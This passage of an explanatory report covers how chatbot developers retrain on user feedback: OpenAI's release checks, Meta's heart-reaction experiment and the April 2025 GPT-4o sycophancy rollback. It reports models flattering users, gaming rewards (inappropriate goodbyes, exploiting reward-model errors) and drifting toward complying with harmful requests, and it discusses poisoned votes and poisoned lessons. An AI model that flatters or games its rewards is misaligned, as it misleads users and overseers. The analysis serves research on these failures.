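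Anthropic selected and paid these crowdworkers and did not have to release each week's model to the public. The experiment suggests that collecting preferences and retraining can fit into a week. Most of the remaining delay for a commercial assistant must then come from deciding what to train and checking the result.

### How OpenAI checks an update

In May 2025 OpenAI published an account of its review process, after withdrawing an update that flattered users. An ordinary update passes through these stages:

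1. Researchers test many small changes to training separately. One might add a new reward signal, another fresher data.
2. They combine the changes that look promising and train a single candidate.
3. They run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
4. Experienced staff talk to the candidate at length. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks", and they are meant to catch faults that the automatic tests miss.
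5. Safety evaluations measure whether the candidate helps malicious users and how it answers high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A model that might have dangerous new abilities also goes through tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and attacks by internal and external testers.
6. A small number of users receive the candidate in an A/B test.
7. OpenAI releases the model in stages and watches how people use it.

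The second stage creates much of the work for the later stages. A change that helps on its own can do harm when combined with others. In the failed update, several changes had each looked beneficial alone. Even ten changes form 45 pairs, before counting larger groups. Nobody tests every combination, so OpenAI has to examine the combined model as if it were new.

The final stage can be short. The April 2025 rollout took two days, and staff monitored the result for two more before deciding that something was wrong. GPT-6 reached paying ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026 and began expanding to free users the next day. One day of partial release may expose crashes and obvious faults, but it is too short for staff to notice people slowly coming to rely on bad advice.

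xAI has run at least one longer trial. It quietly rolled out Grok 4.1 between 1 and 14 November 2025, and reported that the new model was preferred over the previous one 64.78% of the time, according to the news report *Elon Musk’s X rolls out Grok 4.1 model, end-to-end encrypted Chat*. A two-week trial rules out a near-real-time update, however quickly the training runs.

OpenAI promised further checks after April 2025. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. It did not publish how long any stage takes, so outsiders can list the causes of delay but cannot tell how much time each one adds.

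### Where the time goes

The interval between releases is only part of the delay, because the company also has to process the feedback, train on it and test the result. A company that released a model every day could still take weeks to act on a complaint. SpaceXAI collected the data it lists for Grok 4.6 no later than June 2026 and released the model on 12 August. The newest of those data were therefore at least six weeks old at release, although Grok 4.5 had come out only five weeks earlier.

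In principle, reviews can overlap. If each takes two weeks, a company that wants daily releases would need fourteen under way at once, and each candidate would build on others that had not yet passed. If one failed, every later candidate built on it would be in doubt too. Combining many changes into one release avoids this problem and lets one review cover them all, but it also makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault. This explanation is inferred from OpenAI's process, and the company has not given it itself.

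**Repeated safety tests** are the best-documented burden of updating a model. When OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat in August 2026, four weeks after its launch in ChatGPT, it published details of new safety training and evaluations. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions additional tests of how the company's models treat users under 18. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) likewise lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the heavy burdens of changing weights.

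**Regressions in unrelated skills** are also well documented. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended only to improve the length of responses, and withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Grok 4.20 got better at following system prompts, which also made it more likely to follow harmful ones. When the system prompt encouraged misuse in xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. A developer who tested only the intended improvement would have missed both problems. Researchers call the extreme case, in which new training erases old abilities, catastrophic forgetting.

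**Slow or sparse evidence** matters less for ChatGPT than for a small product. OpenAI reports a billion weekly users, so common tasks should generate plenty of reactions even if very few people click a feedback button. It is still hard to judge answers on rare subjects or detect small differences in quality. Some effects also take time to appear however many users there are, such as regret after following a chatbot's advice for a month.

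Even a simple fault can go uncorrected for weeks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its two lower settings, having observed that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the time at a higher setting too, and didn't restore that time until 4 February, 25 days later. OpenAI could fix this by changing the setting back, but unwanted behavior in a model's weights is harder to identify and remove.

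**Business customers need stability**, because a company that has built a service on a model does not want the model's answers to change overnight. When OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for chat, it left the version in its Work and Codex products alone. It gives notice before retiring old models from ChatGPT, 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, and neither retirement affected the API. Business administrators can also control when some new models reach their staff. These arrangements let OpenAI change the chat model without disturbing everyone else, so business customers probably slow ChatGPT's updates less than they would if all products shared one version. However, OpenAI has to test and maintain more versions as a result.

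**Privacy work** must take some time, but no company has published how much. SpaceXAI filters its training data to reduce personal information, honours opt-outs, and anonymised the Cursor data it used for Grok 4.6. Software can do much of this quickly, but human review of conversations would be slower.

Limited **computing power** may also slow releases, though this is an inference. It is a weak explanation for small updates, which usually repeat only post-training, a stage that needs less computing power than pre-training. Cursor's rapid schedule for its coding models shows that a company can train at least some models frequently. The largest assistants need more computing power to train and test, which may still discourage their developers from doing so every day.

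### What the law requires for a modified model

New AI laws add paperwork to major releases, but they do not explain a wait of several weeks for a small update.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified". Training a model to give shorter answers probably wouldn't count, but a long new run of reinforcement learning might. Even when a report is required, the developer needs no approval and can publish it on the day of release.

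The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, later training by the same developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a small update does not restart the whole procedure, but the developer must keep its documents current. For example, SpaceXAI issued a second version of its disclosure on 12 August 2026, the same day it placed Grok 4.6 on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must also keep assessing serious risks, so an update that changed those risks would require more work. Grok 4.5 reached European API customers nine days after its general release, but SpaceXAI did not give a reason in the release notes.

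The United States has a less predictable system. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. 9to5Mac reported that GPT-6 would also go first to a limited group, the members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak.

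Small updates don't seem to go through this process. OpenAI gave the retuned GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users on the day it announced the change, and its notice of October's adjustment to GPT-6 does not mention a restricted first stage. The administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't be sure which updates it covers. A 30-day review could account for much of the delay before a major new model, but not for the weeks between small updates.

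### How much of the delay comes from manipulation

Developers openly test for one of the two kinds of manipulation, a model's tendency to please its users. In 2025, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process. xAI's system card reports several such tests. In one, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 changed its answer in 7% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 4%. In another, xAI asks the same question with opposite opinions added, for instance that aliens are real or that they are not, and compares the two responses. Grok 4.20's responses differed substantially in 35% of pairs, and Grok 4's in 36%.

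These tests add to the work before a release, but the release dates are evidence against the idea that concern about sycophancy sets the pace. OpenAI took about ten weeks over each major GPT-4o update even before it had a release test for sycophancy. After promising to add one, it changed the everyday model more often. Much else changed between 2025 and 2026, including the models and the tools for building them, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new tests. It does show that OpenAI could add a sycophancy test without slowing down overall.

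OpenAI's account of its review process does not mention vote manipulation, and neither do xAI's system card or SpaceXAI's training disclosure. OpenAI's safety evaluations cover malicious users who ask a finished model for harmful help, but not people who try to alter the next model. None of these developers names vote manipulation as the reason for its release schedule.

Their silence is limited evidence. A company may not want to describe its defences to attackers, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. Developers may also have avoided the danger by giving user ratings little influence. In that case, fear of false votes would affect what they train on more than how often they train.

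A slower schedule is a poor defence by itself, because a false vote is still false when the company trains on it a month later. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to look for suspicious accounts, compare ratings with other evidence or study the candidate model's behaviour. Even a long review doesn't catch everything. OpenAI released GPT-6 in chat well over a year after promising sycophancy tests, and 22 days later it was adjusting the version for free users to reduce "overly flattering language".

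### The case for learning without a pause

Some researchers consider the slow cycle a mistake. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticise what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers train a system, freeze it at release and retrain it only when its performance has declined. Their argument covers any system trained by reinforcement learning that works in a world too complex for it to master and still receives a measure of success after release. They argue that the best such system never stops learning.

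They express this with a learning rule σ, which takes the whole history of a system's actions and observations and produces its next policy, or way of behaving. When a developer freezes the weights, the history keeps growing but the policy stays the same. This does no harm in checkers, which researchers have solved completely. It does harm when the world drifts away from the training data, and Behdin and colleagues identify four ways in which that happens:

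- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes.
- Outside conditions change, such as the seasons, markets or regulations.
- The developer's goals change.
- Situations arise that training never covered.

Their main example outside software is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers with passengers that learned continuously from the outcomes. Each match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next match. Lyft credited the system with more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Its engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials that switched between the old and new systems before using the new one everywhere.

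The argument against permanently freezing a model is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how fast the model should learn. A chatbot also never stops learning if its developer retrains it every month. Faster updates are more useful if the world changes a lot within that month, but a chatbot can already look up recent news without new weights. The benefits of faster updates also have to be weighed against the time and work each update takes, which Lyft's long trials illustrate.

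Lyft also had a better measure of success than most chatbots do. Whether a ride was completed is a matter of fact, while a thumbs-up is an opinion that the chatbot's answer may have influenced. Behdin and colleagues treat a system's effect on its users' preferences as a reason to keep learning, since the old policy no longer fits the changed users. But this effect is also a reason for caution, because if a chatbot makes people fonder of flattery and then learns from their new preferences, continual learning will make the chatbot more flattering and its users fonder still of flattery.

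### Faster changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can change a chatbot's behavior quickly by rewriting its system prompt, as OpenAI did overnight in April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another prompt change two weeks later, which helped GPT-4o call the image generator at the right moment. The developer can read a prompt, see exactly what changed and restore the old text. But a prompt can hold only so many instructions, and a model may follow them imperfectly. Storing a single user's preferences in memory is also fast, and a mistake there normally affects only that user.

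A third method stores general lessons that a model can look up. Tablan and colleagues, who work for The Memory Company, tested the company's lesson store, Spark, on customer service for a simulated bank. In each of 97 tasks, a model had to search about 700 policy documents for the rules, help a simulated customer, and make the right changes in a database. The model attempted each task four times. Its weights never changed, but after each conversation it received feedback and wrote a short lesson of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations.

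Mistral Large, an open-weights model, succeeded in 1.6 times as many attempts with a memory as without one when feedback revealed only whether it had succeeded. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded in 2.6 times as many, and completed 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved unaided. For Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when it read lessons the other had stored, so a developer might keep the stored lessons when it replaces the model.

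The gains from corrections probably overstate what a chatbot would achieve in ordinary use. The model repeated the same 97 tasks after receiving the right answers to those it had failed, so part of the improvement came from looking up known answers. The feedback also contained no errors, whereas real users misjudge answers, disagree with each other and sometimes lie.

A shared store could also spread a false lesson to everyone who uses it, as shared weights could, but sooner because it needs no retraining. Spark has automatic filters for malicious and low-value entries, but the experiment did not include users who were trying to deceive it. A false lesson is still easier to remove than a false vote that has already changed the weights, because the lesson is a separate entry that an operator can read and delete.

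## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

OpenAI and xAI reveal little about how much weight they give users' ratings in training. Meta has published the figures for one experiment with Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on the heart emojis that users had attached to earlier replies, then tested it on live traffic. Users gave it up to 28% more hearts, but it was less helpful and sometimes answered a greeting with a goodbye.

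### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that had a clear meaning, was common enough to train on, and was linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested this link by checking whether new users who reacted on their first day were still active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for how many prompts each person sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

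Users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down ratings. These differences are modest, since 8% higher odds would raise a return rate of 50% to about 52%. They also do not show that hearts cause people to return. People who enjoy chatting with a bot are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so a model trained to collect hearts would not necessarily keep more users.

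Hearts are also very rare, appearing on about 0.1% of messages. Other kinds of rating are more common but still scarce. BlenderBot 3's users liked about 2.3% of its messages. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated 0.6% of turns. The researchers think people have little reason to interrupt their work to click a button. Users rarely write positive feedback either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found it in only 1.25% of user messages, because people often left once they had what they wanted.

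*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns that the few users who click its thumbs buttons are self-selected and that the chats they rate may differ from ordinary ones. About three-quarters of those ratings were positive in October and November 2024. Google's developers, by contrast, sent about seven messages with a negative tone for every positive one. The products and users differ, but people may also click a button when they are pleased and type a message when something needs fixing. A developer who relied on only one of these signals could be misled.

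### Predicting who will leave a heart

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples. Each contained a reply, the prompt before it, up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label showing whether the reply had received a heart. A million ordinary messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". To prevent this, the researchers raised the share of hearts to 10%.

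Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate the probability p that a reply would receive a heart. The training loss is logarithmic, like the one used for paired preferences. When p is 10%, the loss is 2.30 if the reply receives a heart and 0.11 if it doesn't.

Most satisfied users leave no reaction, so the label "no heart" does not mean that a reply was bad. The classifier can only learn what distinguishes the replies that received hearts. These tended to be encouraging, to end a conversation warmly or to give facts that seemed correct. The classifier was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

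Hearts also come from separate conversations, whereas reward models usually learn from two responses to the same prompt. To test how much this mattered, the researchers took an Anthropic dataset of paired comparisons and kept one response from each pair, marked good or bad. A classifier trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a reward model trained on the full pairs. The labels still came from deliberate comparisons, so the result does not show that hearts work equally well.

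The classifier was good at predicting how whole models would perform. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues averaged its scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared them with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.8. Even so, Meta could use the scores to reject an unpromising candidate before any user saw it, which would save time in a fast feedback loop. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the score, and a model trained to do so may score well in ways that they did not.

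### Weighing hearts against other rewards

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it on three rewards at once. One came from the heart classifier, and the other two came from reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on comparisons by expert annotators. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt, and the training reinforced the highest-scoring one, with the usual KL penalty.

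The researchers kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and set the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Hearts made up 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight. Each run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors, which is too slow for updates every few hours but would allow a new candidate every few days.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
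| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at about 4% for the lower heart weight and 16% for the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between reward-model scores matter. By the standard preference formula, the lower weight's gap of 0.07 means that a rater would choose the original model's response about 52% of the time, and the higher weight's gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The lower weight therefore reduced helpfulness only a little, while the higher weight reduced it noticeably but not drastically.

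Each version received about a million prompts in the live test. At a base rate of 0.1%, the original model received about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% increase amounts to fewer than 100 extra hearts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7% for the increase. The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger, with an interval of about 19% to 37%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but some people leave many hearts while most leave none, so the real uncertainty is greater.

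The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which were already among the uses that received the most hearts. With one shared model, a person who wants help with a spreadsheet would also get the tone that people seeking company had rewarded.

### Saying goodbye too often

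People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The classifier therefore gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot began to say goodbye at the wrong times. With the higher heart weight, it said "bye" in 2.8% of responses, about four times as often as the original. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message.

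Han and colleagues saw this kind of repetition only at the higher weight and reported no visible reward hacking at the lower one. That assessment seems generous, since the lower weight also nearly tripled the use of "bye". Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which is a disadvantage for anyone whose first request was unclear.

The classifier correctly predicted that both new versions would receive more hearts. The fault was in treating hearts as a measure of quality, so a more accurate classifier would not have fixed it. The problem could have arisen even if every user voted honestly.

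The researchers limited the problem by comparing several weights and favouring a lower one. They also suggest, but did not test, a stricter rule that rewards a response for its predicted hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. This would stop warmth from making up for a less helpful answer, as it can when a developer simply adds the rewards together. A goodbye would earn a reward only where the user might reasonably expect a goodbye.

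### Why hearts conflict with safety

Users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the classifier tended to give valid refusals low scores. Training on those scores alone would have pushed the chatbot towards complying with harmful requests.

Studies of other chatbots also find that people respond badly to refusals. A model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, seven showed that a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers.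 In that analysis, refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%.

Users also react to how a model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least. Participants' views of what a chatbot should do depended far more on how it had responded than on the user's intent. If heart reactions follow the same pattern, developers cannot use them to tell whether a particular refusal was justified.

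Han and colleagues at Meta first tried using a small safety classifier to remove examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour, but this barely reduced the bias against refusals. They then decided against any major filtering, partly to avoid introducing new biases. They left the adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them.

This worked only in part. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with the lower heart weight and to 12.7% with the higher one. The increase is small, and tripling the weight did not make it worse, so some of it may be noise. The researchers say that user feedback is occasionally adversarial, but they do not estimate how many hearts were dishonest. Their experiment therefore gives much clearer evidence of how sincere approval can affect a model than of how false votes can.

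### A more cautious approach to user reactions

Another group at Meta decided not to train directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of responses. The researchers also built classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

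They judged these classifiers unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Like Han and colleagues, they found that people often react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and they compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, which taught the classifier to prefer long answers over useful questions. The share of positive ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the response.

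In the end, Nie and colleagues used only the predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation, and only to help choose which responses the model should imitate. This gives the model less opportunity to exploit these predictions, because it is not rewarded each time it produces a response the classifier overrates.

Version 12 failed despite the reliance on paid annotators. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new chatbot's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users used the chatbot 2.9% less. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

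Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on older prompts. Active users used the first model 10.6% more than the second. A shorter loop can therefore improve a product even if paid annotators supply most of the judgments. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the group released eight versions, testing each for a week and typically giving each version in the comparison 10% of traffic.

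### How many prompts a test needs

The rarity of hearts makes it hard to tell whether an update has helped. Suppose that 0.1% of replies receive a heart and a developer wants to detect a 10% relative increase, to 0.11%. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of observations in each arm, meaning each version's share of the test:

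n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

p is the average of the two rates, 0.00105, and d is the difference between them, 0.0001. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives about 1.6 million prompts per arm. With one million per arm, Meta had about a 59% chance of detecting an increase of this size.

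More common signals need far fewer prompts:

| Signal | Share of messages | Prompts per arm to detect a 10% relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts in Meta AI | 0.1% | 1.6 million |
| Thumbs in Google's coding assistant | 0.6% | 270,000 |
| Likes for BlenderBot 3 | 2.3% | 70,000 |
| Positive or negative tone in messages to Google's assistant | 8% | 19,000 |

The last row comes from automatic analysis of what the developers typed. Nam and colleagues found that the labels from this analysis matched human judgment in 75% of the cases they checked, so this larger supply of data contains more errors.

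A small product cannot measure rare reactions quickly. If a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a day, its developer would need about 33 days to detect the change in hearts, even with all traffic split between two versions. Collecting the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set would take about 1,000 days, if each came from a different message. The developer could test only for large changes, since detecting a 28% increase takes about 230,000 prompts per version, or less than five days. The developer could also use a more common signal, such as whether people keep the output, but this suits coding tools like Cursor better than open-ended conversation.

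A young product from a large company may be in between. Within weeks of its launch, more than 3 million people were prompting Meta's Muse agent each week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. If each person sent ten prompts a week and each arm of the test received 10% of the traffic, the test would take about four days.

The largest assistants get enough prompts to run such tests quickly. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to TechRound. If its users left hearts as rarely as Meta AI's users do, two arms with 10% of the traffic each would reach the required number in about ten minutes. Detecting a 1% relative change would take about 158 million prompts per arm, or about 15 hours.

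These times are too short because prompts from the same person are not independent. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, accounting for this lengthened a planned test from one week to four. A ten-minute test would also miss everyone who uses the product at another time of day. Frequent testing also produces false positives, and a company that tested an ineffective change every day at the 5% level would see about 18 of them a year, half of them favourable.

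Even the largest company has to wait two weeks to find out whether a model trained on heart reactions brings new users back in their second week.

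## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up data and flattery

Meta tried its heart-trained models on a limited share of traffic, but OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a GPT-4o update trained partly on thumbs ratings. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, praised bad ideas so lavishly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users sincerely liked the model's answers, and their approval influenced both its training and the decision to release it. OpenAI's explanation does not attribute the problem to dishonest votes.

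### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their investigation for The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous, and is the main source on the company's internal decisions.

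Users complained about the flattery right away. On Sunday 27 April, according to CTV News, Altman admitted that recent updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared to restore the old weights.

The programmer Willison (2025) published the leaked wording of both prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original prompt, but the company later said that the "vibe" line was not the cause. Other observers noted that the line was much older. According to Fortune (2025), too, the fault probably lay deeper than the prompt. The magazine cited Steven Adler, a former OpenAI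 safety researcher, who thought that nobody could yet fully solve such problems.

OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got it first, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone had it by late Tuesday.

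Most users therefore had the flawed model for about four days. If OpenAI had been retraining every few hours, it would have trained several newer versions on ratings of the flattering answers before staff decided on Sunday that something was wrong.

### What the model praised

In the best-known example, a Reddit user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's planning of production, safety and marketing. It also recommended investing $30,000, according to the Reddit post's title, quoted in Willison (2025). Another user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

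People shared these examples because they were absurd, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the model flattered its users. More seriously, OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a company podcast released in July (OpenAI, 2025) that only a small fraction of the most active users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users had not noticed it. Both groups may have been right about their own chats, because a chatbot has more room for flattery when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan than when a user asks it to convert a recipe to metric units.

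### How a new reward could tip the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes included fresher training data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

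An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary reward itself stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the weight β on the KL penalty is 0.05. The formula for the best balance between reward and penalty then gives these results:

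| Thumbs reward's share of the total weight | Frank answer's lead in combined reward | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 27% |
| 50% | −0.05 | 73% |

The primary reward is higher for the frank answer in every row, but it counts for less as the thumbs reward gains weight. The model's behaviour changes sharply around the point where the two rewards cancel out, so a developer could easily misjudge the effect of a modest increase in the thumbs reward's weight.

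OpenAI has not published the real weights or said how much each change contributed. It reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain what role fresher data might have played. To separate the causes, researchers would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and OpenAI did not report doing this.

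Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Chen explained that training a model to win more thumbs-up ratings can make it more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". These accounts agree, but they all come from OpenAI or its staff, so they are not independent.

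It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as part of how it generally teaches its models, but about three days later it described a reward based on them as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, for example to choose answers for the model to imitate.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

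OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Engineers had trained many versions of the update and chosen a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

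The A/B test was a poor check on HH because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same measure. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked HH. How often users came back was a somewhat different measure, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

OpenAI had one check that did not depend on users' approval. Its Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But one member of the team told the Times that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and heaped approval on users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

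If the testers had only a vague sense of unease, the main fault was the missing test. But if they had already identified the problem, OpenAI had the warning it needed and gave more weight to its usage figures. On either account, managers chose the A/B results over the testers' judgment, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

User feedback also helped expose the mistake. The people who complained over the weekend posted whole answers and explained what was wrong with them, detail that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot convey.

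### The earlier version was sycophantic too

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and told the public that GG gave "more balanced responses". But GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Its developers could not restore an older personality without losing those improvements, because both were in the same weights.

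GG's flattery is hard to explain by the new thumbs reward alone. If OpenAI first used that reward in HH, it made an existing tendency worse, and the earlier flattery must have had other causes. Paid raters may have been one of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how models can tailor their responses "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", which could apply to paid raters as well as users.

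The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH cannot account for most of these cases, because it was available to everyone for only a few days in April. Altman and other leaders had begun receiving emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and other cases followed through the spring and summer. Individual cases also cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis without a chatbot.

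### New tests and new pressures

After the rollback, OpenAI promised stricter release checks and clearer announcements that would cover even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April changes in detail because it expected them to have little effect.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was OpenAI's first major replacement for GPT-4o as the default model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the main model gave sycophantic responses less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

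The offline scores may overstate the improvement if OpenAI used a similar scoring method in training and testing, because a model can learn to score well without becoming more honest. The live results are better evidence because they come from ordinary conversations, but they are preliminary, and OpenAI did not explain how it decided which responses were sycophantic.

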